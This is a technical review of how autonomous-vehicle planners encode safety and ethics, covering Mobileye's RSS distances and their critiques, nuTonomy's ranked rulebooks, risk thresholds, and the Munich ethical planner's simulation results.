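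Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist, both are travelling straight, and $a$ and $b$ are 1 m/s² and $\mu$ is 0.2 m (invented values). The formula then requires a gap of 0.7 m for a response time of 0.5 s, and 2.2 m for 1 s. Germany's 1.5 m lies between the two, so RSS could permit a pass that is illegal in Germany, or forbid one that is legal, depending on how quickly the engineer thinks cyclists correct a swerve. A passing law also protects cyclists from fright and from the vehicle's draught, which a formula about collisions leaves out.

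At junctions, RSS gives one route priority over another, but a car with priority can't ignore cars on the other route. If a car is stuck in the junction after its light has turned red, a driver approaching on green must brake if there is room.

### Pedestrians in view and out of view

For pedestrians, RSS keeps the same structure but uses different numbers. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* considers someone standing in a residential street who might set off in any direction. With a half-second response time and 2 m/s² for both acceleration and braking, that person could cover 50 cm before stopping, so the car must be able to stay outside a circle of that radius. For a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, Mobileye gives about 15 m with the same parameters. The calculation that produces the 50 cm figure gives only about 5 m here, so the larger figure reflects either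 a further assumption or an error.

RSS gives a car priority over a pedestrian waiting at a red light. The car may assume that the person will stay on the pavement, so it can pass at normal speed. If they step out while the car still has room to stop, it must brake. If they step out too late for it to stop, RSS does not hold the car responsible for hitting them. This rule does not depend on the person's gaze or hesitation, though a learned model might use these to predict the step, and a planner could still slow down because of them.

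Blocked views are harder to handle. If a child might run out at 10 km/h from behind any parked car, Mobileye calculates that a car would have to stay below 1 m/s, slower than walking pace, to guard against this, even when passing 5 m from the parked cars. Mobileye rejects this as too defensive. Instead, it sets a reasonable top speed for the street and adds a test for collisions. The car is not responsible if, once the child became visible, it braked without first accelerating and its average speed until the impact was lower than the child's, which is 10 km/h in this example.

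Thornton's crosswalk planner handled a similar uncertainty by using the probability that someone was there, while RSS lists things the car may assume won't happen.

### What the guarantee covers

The RSS proof shows that a car will not be responsible for a collision, as RSS defines responsibility, if it always makes the proper response, it perceives the scene correctly, and its own brakes perform as assumed. This is narrower than Mobileye's claim that a car governed by RSS "will never cause an accident".

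Under RSS's definition, whoever departs from the proper response is responsible for the crash, and the proper response of a front car includes not braking harder than $b_{max}$. In the Porsche example, the driver who braked at 12.57 m/s² would therefore be at fault for being hit from behind, though most people would disagree.

In some collisions, nobody involved is responsible. For example, the car ahead may swerve at the last moment and reveal a stationary vehicle. The RSS car could assume that the driver ahead was keeping a safe distance from whatever was in front, so it may hit the stationary vehicle without having broken a rule. At 30 m/s, avoiding this collision would take a gap of about 45 m even with braking at 10 m/s², and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that motorway drivers often keep much less.

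The guarantee also doesn't cover being hit by another vehicle, since a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can't avoid one that swerves into it. Mobileye's analysis of crash types excludes mechanical failure, loss of control and collisions with stationary objects. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the car will make progress toward its destination.

The largest condition on the safety proof is accurate perception. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a stationary vehicle 150 m ahead of a car travelling at 30 m/s. A 5 m error in the vehicle's position is only about 3% of the distance, but it can put the vehicle in the wrong lane. The car must immediately start braking at 3 m/s² if the vehicle is in its own lane, but can drive on if it is not. They treat such errors in a separate statistical argument, so the safety of the whole car is probabilistic even though the planning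 rule has a proof.

### Ice, slopes and better brakes

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined what happens to the following distance on real roads in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. Their criticism is pointed but not fully independent, because Intel paid for the work and employed Weast.

Koopman and colleagues found a flaw in the formula itself. It compares only where the two cars stop, so it misses collisions that happen before then. Suppose both cars are doing 50 km/h, the front one can brake at only 3 m/s² and the rear one brakes at 8 m/s². With the other values unchanged, the formula gives a required gap of zero, because the rear car stops so much sooner. But the rear car closes in while it is still responding, so it needs a gap of about 1.7 m to avoid a collision. The original proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the front car has the stronger brakes.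 They supply an extra term that does.

Physical conditions are a bigger problem. A downhill slope works against the brakes, and a bend uses grip that the tyres need for stopping. The front car may brake on a cleared strip of road while the rear car's wheels, slightly to one side, are on ice. Koopman and colleagues calculated that the required gap at 90 km/h ranges from 1.4 m to 727 m, depending on how well each car can brake. A car that always allowed for the worst case would keep too long a gap to be practical on a dry road.

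Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already said that the parameters could differ for wet roads, snow and ice. That answers the objection only if the car knows the condition of the road it is on. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as "flat, dry and about 55 mph", each with its own proven distance. Software would estimate which region applies and switch between them. It could also use circumstantial evidence, for example by slowing right down when a ball rolls into the street, because a child may follow. The proof then holds within each region, but the choice of region remains uncertain. If the software missed a patch of ice, the car would keep a distance proven for a different road surface.

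*ScenePilot* (2026) describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative and notes that a car that can't stop in time may still avoid a collision by braking and steering together. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) criticises how RSS assigns blame, because a driver who departs from the proper response may be helping other road users. Mobileye concedes that it is odd for RSS to blame only the car with priority when it hits one that pulled out in front of it, but defends this as deliberate strictness towards its own car.

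### A standard for the assumptions

Regulators have not fixed the numbers as Mobileye hoped, but the engineering body IEEE published a standard on the subject, IEEE 2846, in 2022. Weast chaired the working group for more than two years, and IEEE (2022) reports that Francesca Favaro of Waymo then took over as acting chair. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), the standard lists the minimum assumptions that safety models must consider about how vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists may foreseeably move in a given set of driving scenarios. It doesn't prescribe RSS.

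Developers still need values for those assumptions. A recommended practice from IEEE (2024) describes ways to choose them, update them as a scene develops and validate them. The working group's page, *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, warns that following the practice doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system. Mobileye says that an industry standard in China uses RSS itself as the basis for minimum distances and proper responses.

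### Tests around learned planners

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) leaves TransFuser v6, an end-to-end model trained by imitation, unchanged and adds a guard between it and the controls. If a command breaks one of the guard's five written rules, the guard replaces it with the nearest command that doesn't break any. One rule uses a simplified RSS distance that leaves out acceleration during the response time. The others cover speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and steering too sharply at speed.

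The closed-loop test, in which the car's choices affected what happened next, used 100 pairs of short simulated routes. The two routes in each pair had the same hazard on the same road, but one used familiar objects and the other used unfamiliar ones.

| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar routes completed cleanly | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Familiar routes completed cleanly | 93.3% | 92.3% |
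| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Routes with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Routes with a penalty for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

Timeouts also rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. The benchmark's overall driving score, which counts both progress and infractions, hardly changed on the unfamiliar routes (79.5 to 80.0) and fell on the familiar ones (90.2 to 86.7). Under this score, the added delay roughly cancelled out the benefit of fewer collisions. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues object to the score for that reason, and it is hard to disagree when the collisions involve pedestrians.

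The results are better evidence about guards in general than about RSS, because all five rules were active together. The figures without the guard come from a public leaderboard rather than from a new run alongside the guarded version, so variation between runs could explain part of the difference.

The guard also depends partly on the model it checks, because the same network that issues the commands supplies the guard's object detections, scene map and planned path. Radar provides a partial independent check. In one test, the model mistook a painted wall for open road and accelerated, but the guard stopped the car because the radar had detected something solid.

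When the model steered into the oncoming lane, the guard could only stop the car and leave it there until time ran out. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) reports the same weakness in a braking layer that doesn't use RSS. In its tests, an injected fault hid an obstacle from a learned driver, which hit the obstacle in every run. With the braking layer, the car stopped in time but didn't complete the route.

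Engineers can also use RSS during training. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) adds a risk measure based on RSS distances to the reward for a planner trained by reinforcement learning. A planner trained this way can learn to keep its distance before a checker has to intervene, but the distance is then only a soft constraint. A car could combine both uses, with a planner that learned from the formula in training and a checker that still enforces it as a hard limit on the road.

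## nuTonomy's rulebooks: ranked rules in place of weights

RSS restricts what a planner may do, but within those restrictions someone still has to decide how much discomfort a shorter journey is worth. The self-driving company nuTonomy, part of the car-parts group Aptiv, mostly avoided setting such weights by ranking its requirements. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method with simplified examples. A rulebook is a set of rules ranked by importance, from human safety at the top to comfort and progress at the bottom.

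### Degrees of violation

In a rulebook, a rule is a function $r$ that gives every possible outcome $x$ a score $r(x) \ge 0$. A score of zero means the outcome complies with the rule, and higher scores mean worse violations. An outcome includes the movements of the car and everyone else in the scene.

The simplest way to write a speed limit of 45 km/h is to score 0 if the car always stays below it and 1 otherwise. Censi and colleagues advise against this because, once the car has to break the limit for a more important reason, driving at 46 km/h and driving at 90 both score 1. They suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. Suppose the car can get clear of a hazard by reaching 50 km/h and speeding for 3 seconds, or by reaching 65 km/h and speeding for 2. The faster option has the lower score if only time counts (2 against 3), but the slower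 one has the lower score if time is multiplied by excess (15 against 40).

The suggested score for collisions with people is the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a car that can no longer avoid hitting someone still improves its score a great deal by braking.

The choice of score can change which trajectory ranks higher. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for self-driving systems, includes formulas for 19 driving rules. It normally scores the gap to other vehicles by its worst moment, which favours a car that is slightly too close for a long time over one that is much too close for an instant. Adding up the shortfall over the whole trajectory instead can reverse that preference. Chang and colleagues also report that their rules and rankings agree well with a public dataset of people's preferences between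 trajectories.

A rulebook scores every outcome on every rule, so it never makes the planning problem infeasible. The planner picks the least bad outcome available, without the slack variables that Gerdes and Thornton needed.

### From ranked rules to ranked outcomes

Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ breaks more badly, there is a higher-ranked rule on which $x$ does better:

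$$x \lesssim y \iff \text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ some } r' > r \text{ has } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

If each rule has its own rank, the rulebook is an ordinary priority order. But a rulebook can also give two rules equal rank or leave their relative rank unspecified.

Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that meets an obstacle in its lane. Trajectory *a* stops at the obstacle, *b* stays in the lane but passes too close, *c* crosses the lane boundary to leave enough room, and *d* does the same as *c* by a longer path. Their rulebook puts "don't get blocked" at the top and "keep the path short" at the bottom, with clearance and lane keeping in between and unranked against each other. Under these rules, *a* is the worst option and *c* beats *d*, but *b* and *c* are not comparable. A regulator could publish such a rulebook and let manufacturers decide whether clearance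 or lane keeping takes priority. A weighted sum can't leave that undecided, because it gives every option a total.

Developers then refine the rulebook with three operations until it settles every choice. They can rank two rules that had no order between them. In the example, ranking clearance above lane keeping selects *c*, and the reverse selects *b*. They can merge rules of equal rank into one, for instance by adding them with positive weights. Or they can add a new rule below all the others. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these operations reverses a strict preference the rulebook already had.

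Adding a rule anywhere but the bottom of the ranking can reverse an existing preference between two trajectories, which limits the idea of an international rulebook with local additions. If the international rulebook already included comfort, a new local traffic rule would have to rank below comfort to avoid such reversals. The international rulebook therefore has to stop before the comfort rules or reserve a place above them for local law.

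Merging rules also brings back weights on a small scale. In one of nuTonomy's tests, the car had to get around a stationary vehicle and into the left lane before a left turn. The planner summed two penalties, one for changing lanes close to the junction and a weighted one for turning the wheel, and the chosen path depended on the weight. The ranking only guarantees that such weights cannot affect higher-ranked rules.

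nuTonomy's software searched a graph of possible movements for the trajectory that best satisfied the ranked rules. Engineers call this minimum-violation planning.

### Two vehicles at 12 metres

Censi and colleagues tested how different rankings affected the planner of their research car, a Renault Zoe. In one test they made the planner respond as if two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, both moving towards the car at 1 m/s. One was in the oncoming lane, and the other was driving the wrong way in the car's lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed 12.9 m to stop. If it braked at once and kept straight, it would still be travelling at about 4 m/s on impact.

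The collision rule scored each trajectory by the car's expected speed at impact. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When the rulebook ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding those caused by someone else, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way.

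The second choice fits the later argument by D'Amato and colleagues that a car may not endanger one road user to rescue another. But the ranking doesn't limit how much worse the blameless crash may be. A car with this rulebook would let itself be hit head-on at high speed, through no fault of its own, rather than bump an innocent driver's car at walking pace. Censi and colleagues overstate when they say that the example fully captures RSS, because it copies the idea of blame but none of the safe distances.

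In another test, the car overtook a stationary vehicle. The score for clearance was $\max(0,\, C_0 - l)$, where $l$ is the smallest sideways gap and $C_0$ is the desired gap. With lane keeping ranked first, the car stayed in its lane and passed too close. With clearance ranked first, it crossed the lane boundary and left enough room. These tests confirm that the planner follows the ranking, but they don't measure how safely a car with a rulebook drives.

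### Written rules above learned ones

nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules, for driving itself in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimate that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. That count includes rare cases such as not scaring farm animals. They regard only the top place of human safety as settled. They want regulators to decide the other important priorities after a public debate, and think engineers shouldn't make those choices.

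People write the top-ranked rules as formulas, while some of the lowest-ranked ones come from observed driving. A developer can use inverse reinforcement learning to find a scoring function, or learn some of the priorities from data. Thresholds such as the clearance $C_0$ are also good candidates for learning, because a car can then adapt to local habits. Censi and colleagues argue that such learning can never compromise safety, even if someone tampers with the data, because the written safety rules rank higher.

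That argument only covers harms that the written rules describe. Suppose the top rule forbids collisions and the car learns its clearance from a city where drivers pass cyclists at half a metre. The car will pass at half a metre too, without violating any rule in its rulebook. To prevent this, a designer can write the legal minimum gap as a separate rule near the top and use the learned threshold only to increase the gap. The car can still adapt where drivers leave more room than the law requires.

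### Ranking the cyclist's gap

On the road with the double yellow line, passing the cyclist within the lane leaves half a metre, and leaving the full 1.5 m puts the car one metre over the line. Suppose that avoiding collisions ranks first in every version of the rulebook. The order of the remaining rules then determines what the car does:

| Order below "no collisions" | If the oncoming lane is clear | If traffic fills the oncoming lane |
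|---|---|---|
| Clearance, lane keeping, delay | Stays behind | Stays behind |
| Delay, clearance, lane keeping | Squeezes past | Squeezes past |
| Clearance, delay, lane keeping | Crosses at once | Stays behind |
| Clearance, delay over 30 s, lane keeping | Crosses once the wait exceeds 30 s | Stays behind |

If the rule against delay is ranked last, the car never overtakes the cyclist, because following breaks only that rule. Crossing the line even for a moment counts as worse than an hour of delay.

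If delay ranks above clearance, the car squeezes past even when the other lane is empty. Suppose it starts in the middle of its lane and takes 30 m to move out and another 30 m to move back. The path with the full gap is about 8 cm longer, which adds less than a hundredth of a second at 10 m/s. Because delay ranks higher, the car gives up a metre of clearance to save that time.

Ranking delay between the other two rules protects the cyclist, but the car then crosses a double yellow line to save a single second. The last row fixes this by using the score $\max(0,\, \text{delay} - 30)$. Up to 30 seconds, every option scores zero for delay, so the car follows the lane-keeping rule and waits. After that, it crosses as soon as the oncoming lane is clear and leaves the cyclist the full 1.5 m, compared with only 1.33 m for the planner with squared penalties. Here, too, delay must include the time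 already spent behind the bicycle.

Someone still has to choose the 30-second limit, just as someone had to choose the weights. But a regulator or a cyclist can understand and dispute "wait up to 30 seconds before crossing the line" much more easily than "20 points per metre". The limit is only a partial fix, because once the wait exceeds 30 seconds, even a hundredth of a second more delay outranks any distance driven on the wrong side of the road, so the car might return to its lane later than it should.

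### Tiny breaches and noisy measurements

The same difficulty affects priority orders in general. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two plans. The first has a violation of 3.005 on the higher rule and 100 on the lower one, and the second has 3.006 and 2. The strict ranking selects the first plan, although it is only 0.001 better on the higher rule and fifty times worse on the lower one.

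Suppose a cyclist wobbles outwards while the car is alongside, and every available trajectory leaves too small a gap. One trajectory falls 40.0 cm short and another 40.1 cm. If comfort ranks below the gap rule, the planner takes the first even if that means braking painfully hard. The car's sensors can't measure a gap to the millimetre, so the choice depends on measurement noise. A planner that chooses again ten times a second could switch back and forth between the two.

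The problem doesn't arise when several options comply fully. If the required gap is 1.5 m, passes at 1.6 m and 2 m both score zero, and the next rule determines the choice. But predicted risk is almost never exactly zero or equal for two trajectories. If the top rule is "minimise the risk of collision", it will determine nearly every choice, and the rules below it will have almost no effect.

Halder and colleagues deal with this by sorting violations into bands. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h and exceeding it by 1 km/h can fall into the same band, with 10 km/h in a higher one. If two plans' violations of a rule fall into the same band, the plans tie on that rule and the next rule decides between them.

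Bands also let a single total score reproduce the ranking exactly, because the smallest difference on a higher rule is one whole band and the lower rules can only add up to a fixed maximum. This is impossible in general with continuous scores, since a lower rule can always outweigh a small enough breach of a higher one. In an example with a broken-down vehicle in the lane, a collision adds 32 points, each of six bands of lost progress adds 4, and each of three bands for leaving the lane adds 1. Lost progress and leaving the lane add at most 27 points together, so they can never outweigh a collision. The best trajectory passes the vehicle, returns to its lane and scores 5.

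However, two nearly identical plans on either side of a band's edge still differ by a whole band. Within a band, the planner ignores differences on the higher rule and may choose the plan that does worse on that rule. Halder and colleagues tested this on a simple mathematical system with eight ranked requirements. In one case with five bands per requirement, the planner broke the second requirement more than it had to, which allowed it to meet the third. Narrower bands reduced such departures from the ranking across 10,000 random cases, but they bring back the sensitivity to tiny differences.

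### Thresholds for acceptable risk

A threshold is another way to stop a high rule from dominating. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, replaces each rule's score with

$$r_{\text{risk}}(\tau) = \max\{\rho(r_\tau) - \gamma,\; 0\}$$

Here $r_\tau$ is the uncertain violation that trajectory $\tau$ would cause, $\rho$ turns it into a single number, and $\gamma$ is the largest acceptable value. The designer can choose a different $\rho$ for each rule, such as the average or worst-case violation. All trajectories with values below $\gamma$ tie.

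In her example, a car is driving at 15 m/s towards a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 m ahead. Avoiding collisions ranks first and lane keeping second, with traffic flow and comfort below them. The collision score is the square of the impact speed.

| Trajectory | Chance that someone steps out | Score if they do | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
| Slow gently (1 m/s²) | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |
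| Brake to a stop (4.5 m/s²) | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Keep going, 1 m out of lane | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

Slowing gently has the highest average score because some pedestrians take it as a sign that the car is yielding. If the designer uses the average score and allows no risk or lane deviation, the car brakes to a stop, and it would do so for every such group it passed. If the designer accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of collision, the car keeps going. If the designer is stricter about collisions but tolerates a metre of lane deviation, the car moves over. If the designer uses the worst case, sets the threshold between 175 and 225 and tolerates no lane deviation, the car slows gently.

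The order of the rules is the same in all four cases, so much of the judgement that went into choosing weights now goes into choosing thresholds. Wongpiromsarn accepts that no trajectory is best for everyone. Thresholds also have a drawback, because once a risk is acceptable, the planner ignores any further reduction, even one that would not make anything else worse. A designer could repeat the rule without a threshold near the bottom of the rulebook to break any remaining ties.

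### Ranking in real time

A strict priority order usually takes more computation than a weighted sum. The standard method solves a separate optimisation for each rank, so a rulebook with a dozen ranks needs a dozen optimisations per plan. *Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference* (2025) gives this extra computation as a reason few real-time systems have used ranked preferences, and offers a faster approximation for traffic in which each road user has their own ranking. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (2026) applies graph search to rulebooks, including those with unranked rules.

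*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) presents an algorithm that can stop at any time. It divides the possible driving policies into regions, discards regions that can't contain the best policy, and reports how far its current answer might be from the optimum. Wongpiromsarn tested it on a simulated motorway merge with rules for collisions, braking by the car behind, following distance and comfort.

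The Torc planner uses widely separated weights instead of a strict order, also to avoid the computation that repeated optimisation requires. Hajieghrary and colleagues report that it typically took 28 milliseconds to produce a plan, and at most 104 with a time limit on the optimiser. In 150 simulated scenes based on real traffic, its average compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules was almost identical to that of the recorded human drivers, but its compliance with speed limits was 2.3 percentage points lower and the car left the drivable surface more often. Twelve of the 25 rules in the scoring system, including those for stop signs and for yielding at crosswalks, had no dedicated term in the planner. The scenes rarely tested some of these, so high scores on them are weak evidence that the planner follows them.

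Halder and colleagues would use minimum-violation planning only as a last resort. An ordinary planner first looks for a trajectory that satisfies every requirement. If it fails, a repair step may try to fix the attempt. If that also fails, the car looks for the least bad violation. A remote operator or an automatic check should approve the result, and without approval the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre.

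A ranking also can't help with a violation that the planner detects too late. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car that obeys a rule at every step until it is close to a traffic sign and has no compliant trajectory left. In the proposed planner, people still write the three rules and rank them, with collision avoidance first, and reinforcement learning helps the planner anticipate which rule the car is about to break.

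## The Munich planner: weighing expected harm under a risk limit

A planner that gives collision risk top priority will brake for every group of pedestrians it passes unless someone decides how much risk is acceptable. *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023), from the Technical University of Munich (TUM), combines a limit on acceptable risk with a cost function that divides the remaining risk among road users. Geisslinger's dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), adds further tests and a survey.

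### A risk for each person

The planner first generates candidate trajectories. It varies the car's sideways position and speed two seconds ahead, and connects the start to each end point with a smooth curve. It repeats this ten times a second.

A neural network then predicts where each road user will be, using up to two seconds of their past movement, the movement of others nearby and a map. Each prediction is a bell-shaped probability distribution over positions. The collision probability $p$ is the share of this distribution that the car's body would overlap.

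The harm in a collision depends mainly on how abruptly it changes a person's speed. For road user $A$ in a collision with $B$, the change is

$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B\,u}{m_A+m_B}, \qquad u^2 = v_A^2 - 2v_Av_B\cos\alpha + v_B^2$$

where $m$ is mass, $v$ is speed, $\alpha$ is the angle between their directions and $u$ is their speed relative to each other. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s hits an 80 kg pedestrian who is standing still. The pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 m/s and the car's by only 0.5 m/s. A second formula turns the change into harm on a scale from 0 to 1:

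$$H = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{area}}}$$

$H$ is the probability of an injury of grade 3 or higher on a medical scale with a maximum of 6. The researchers fitted the constants to US crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and people without that protection. The term $c_{area}$ depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. In the raw data, a hit on the driver's side looks worse than one on the passenger side, because there is always a driver but often no passenger. Geisslinger corrected for this by treating both sides alike. The model leaves out age and gender, in keeping with German ethics guidelines.

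A person's risk $R$ on a trajectory is the highest value of $p \times H$ over the two seconds. Adding up the values for successive moments would count the same possible collision several times.

### Four weights and one limit

Four of the planner's five principles are terms in a cost function. For $n$ risks, they are:

- **Least total risk:** $J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i$
- **Equal treatment:** $J_E = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|R_i-R_j|$, the average difference between two risks
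- **Priority for the worst-off:** $J_M = (\max_i H_i)^{\gamma}$, the worst possible harm, however unlikely. The exponent $\gamma \ge 1$ scales it down to a size comparable with the other terms.
- **Responsibility:** $J_R = \sum_i r_iR_i$, where $r_i$ is at least 0 and less than 1 and measures how far a road user is responsible for the danger

The planner combines them with weights:

$$J_{risk} = w_BJ_B + w_EJ_E + w_MJ_M - \frac{w_B}{n}J_R$$

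Geisslinger gives invented choices between two options to show why none of the first three principles is enough alone:

| Principle used alone | Chosen option | Rejected option |
|---|---|---|
| Least total risk | One person has a 50% chance of harm 1.0, the other has none | Both have a 50% chance of harm 0.6 |
| Equal treatment | Both are certain to suffer harm 1.0 | One has a 10% chance of harm 0.1, the other has none |
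| Priority for the worst-off | One is certain to suffer harm 0.6, the other 0.5 | Both have a 50% chance of harm 1.0 |

The responsibility term $r_i$ discounts a road user's risk. If a pedestrian has $r_i = 0.3$, the planner counts only 70% of their risk towards the total. The planner assigns responsibility to a road user when a possible collision lies outside the area they could legally reach, and it assigns a little to every motor vehicle because of its mass. The researchers keep $r_i$ below 1 so that nobody's risk drops out, but they leave the actual values open. They also accept that software can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who runs into the road to escape an attacker.

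The equality term can make the total cost fall when the safest person becomes less safe, even though nobody benefits. A small increase in the lowest risk raises the first term by $w_B/n$ per unit of risk but reduces the second by $2w_E/n$, so the cost falls if $w_E$ is more than half of $w_B$. The equal weights that Geisslinger and colleagues used in their published test meet this condition.

The fifth principle, maximum acceptable risk, sets a limit, $R_{max}$. The planner discards every trajectory whose risk exceeds it and chooses the remaining one with the lowest sum of risk, delay and discomfort. If no physically possible, collision-free trajectory stays below the limit, the planner ignores delay and discomfort and minimises $J_{risk}$ alone. The limit is a hard constraint that the planner lifts only when it can't be met, so the planner doesn't need a slack variable with a very large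 weight. Below the limit, a large enough saving in time can still outweigh any of the four weighted principles.

### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which considers only the risk to the car's own occupants, and a standard one, which ignores risk. They tested all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios from cities, country roads and motorways, some reproducing recorded traffic and others deliberately dangerous. The ethical planner exposed the car's occupants to about as much risk as the selfish one did, and vulnerable road users to much less, judging by the 100 highest risks for each group.

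The dissertation repeats the test with weights from a survey (0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off) and adds up the harm $H$ from all simulated collisions:

| Planner | Car's occupants | Vulnerable road users | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Ethical (three principles) | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
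| Least total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equal treatment only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

Most of the improvement over the standard planner comes from considering risk at all, since even the selfish planner nearly halved the total. The ethical planner then reduced harm to vulnerable road users by a further 56%, while harm to the car's occupants rose by 6%. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the automated car. However, most of the added harm fell on people in other vehicles, for whom it rose by 1.07, compared with 0.51 for the car's own occupants.

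Minimising total risk alone did almost as well for vulnerable road users and slightly better overall. This only weakly supports adding the other principles, but the totals come from few accidents, so small differences could be due to chance.

The simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so a slow vehicle might hit it from behind when a real driver would have braked. The researchers therefore left the responsibility principle out of the test. They also assumed that the car detected everyone correctly and followed its trajectory exactly. The clouds of probability spread past the edges of the road into places where vehicles can't go, which makes the estimated chance of a collision too low. TUM planned to follow the simulations with road tests in its research vehicle, EDGAR.

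Later work addresses some of these gaps. Tolksdorf (2026) presents a planner that allows for noisy detection and for pedestrians who come into view late, and selects the manoeuvre with the least risk. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) argues that a car must consider the risk as each road user would see it. The Munich planner relies on the car's own sensors, so if a driver swerves to avoid something the car can't detect, the planner may assign responsibility to that driver and discount their risk. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses the terms for total risk and equality as costs when training a learned planner, rather than to check each trajectory.

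### Why a lower limit helps, up to a point

In Geisslinger's simulation, the car was behind a slow scooter on a country road with trucks coming the other way. Without a risk limit, the penalty for driving slowly outweighed the risk, and the car overtook. With a limit of one in ten million, it stayed behind the scooter, although nobody had written a rule about overtaking. This worked only when the car looked two seconds ahead, because with a one-second horizon it could not assess the danger properly before pulling out.

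The companion study, *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023), borrows the idea of weighing risks against benefits from the approval of medicines. It estimates an acceptable risk by comparing automated cars with other kinds of transport, and reports that lower thresholds can reduce risk in the 2,000 scenarios. The dissertation gives detailed results:

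| Risk limit | Average risk, standard planner (per 100,000) | Average risk, ethical planner (per 100,000) | Total harm, ethical planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 3.83 | 15.21 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.29 | 3.38 | 14.13 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7.13 | 2.62 | 13.32 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7.25 | 2.46 | 12.00 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8.63 | 2.48 | 12.73 |

A lower limit helps by ruling out risky manoeuvres that the cost function would have allowed to save time, and by making the ethical planner switch sooner to selecting trajectories by risk alone. The standard planner has no risk term, so when every trajectory exceeds the limit, it presumably selects by speed and lane position again. That would explain why its average risk starts rising at a less strict limit.

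Even the ethical planner did slightly worse at the strictest risk limit. Geisslinger attributes this to the simulation, where other road users never react, so a car that slows or stops may cause more accidents. On a real road, a very low limit would more likely leave the car hardly moving.

None of these limits is ready for use on the road. If the estimates were accurate, a car that ran a one in 100,000 risk of serious injury every two seconds would cause one about every 56 hours. Each limit applies to a single plan, so a developer would also need to control how often the car comes close to it.

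### Ranking people in an emergency

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) proposes a different way to divide harm, called ethical valence theory. In this theory, every road user has a claim not to be hurt, and the worse the injury would be, the stronger the claim. Each user also has a valence, a rank that reflects whom society would prefer to protect. In one possible ranking, young pedestrians come first and adults in vehicles last.

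A "moral profile" then settles conflicts between the car's occupants and everyone else. Under risk-averse altruism, the car protects the person with the highest valence unless this puts its occupants at severe risk. Under threshold egoism, it protects its occupants unless this puts someone with a higher valence at severe risk. A risk is severe if the change in speed exceeds a threshold, such as 6.9 m/s for a pedestrian or 7.8 m/s for a vehicle's occupants in a frontal crash.

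Evans and colleagues work through a case in which the car must hit a young pedestrian, another vehicle or a wall. At 15 m/s, every option is severe, so the altruistic car protects its occupants and hits the pedestrian, while the egoistic car hits the wall. At 7.5 m/s, hitting either the wall or the pedestrian falls below the threshold, and the two cars swap choices. The altruistic car therefore hits the pedestrian only at the higher speed, where the collision would hurt them more.

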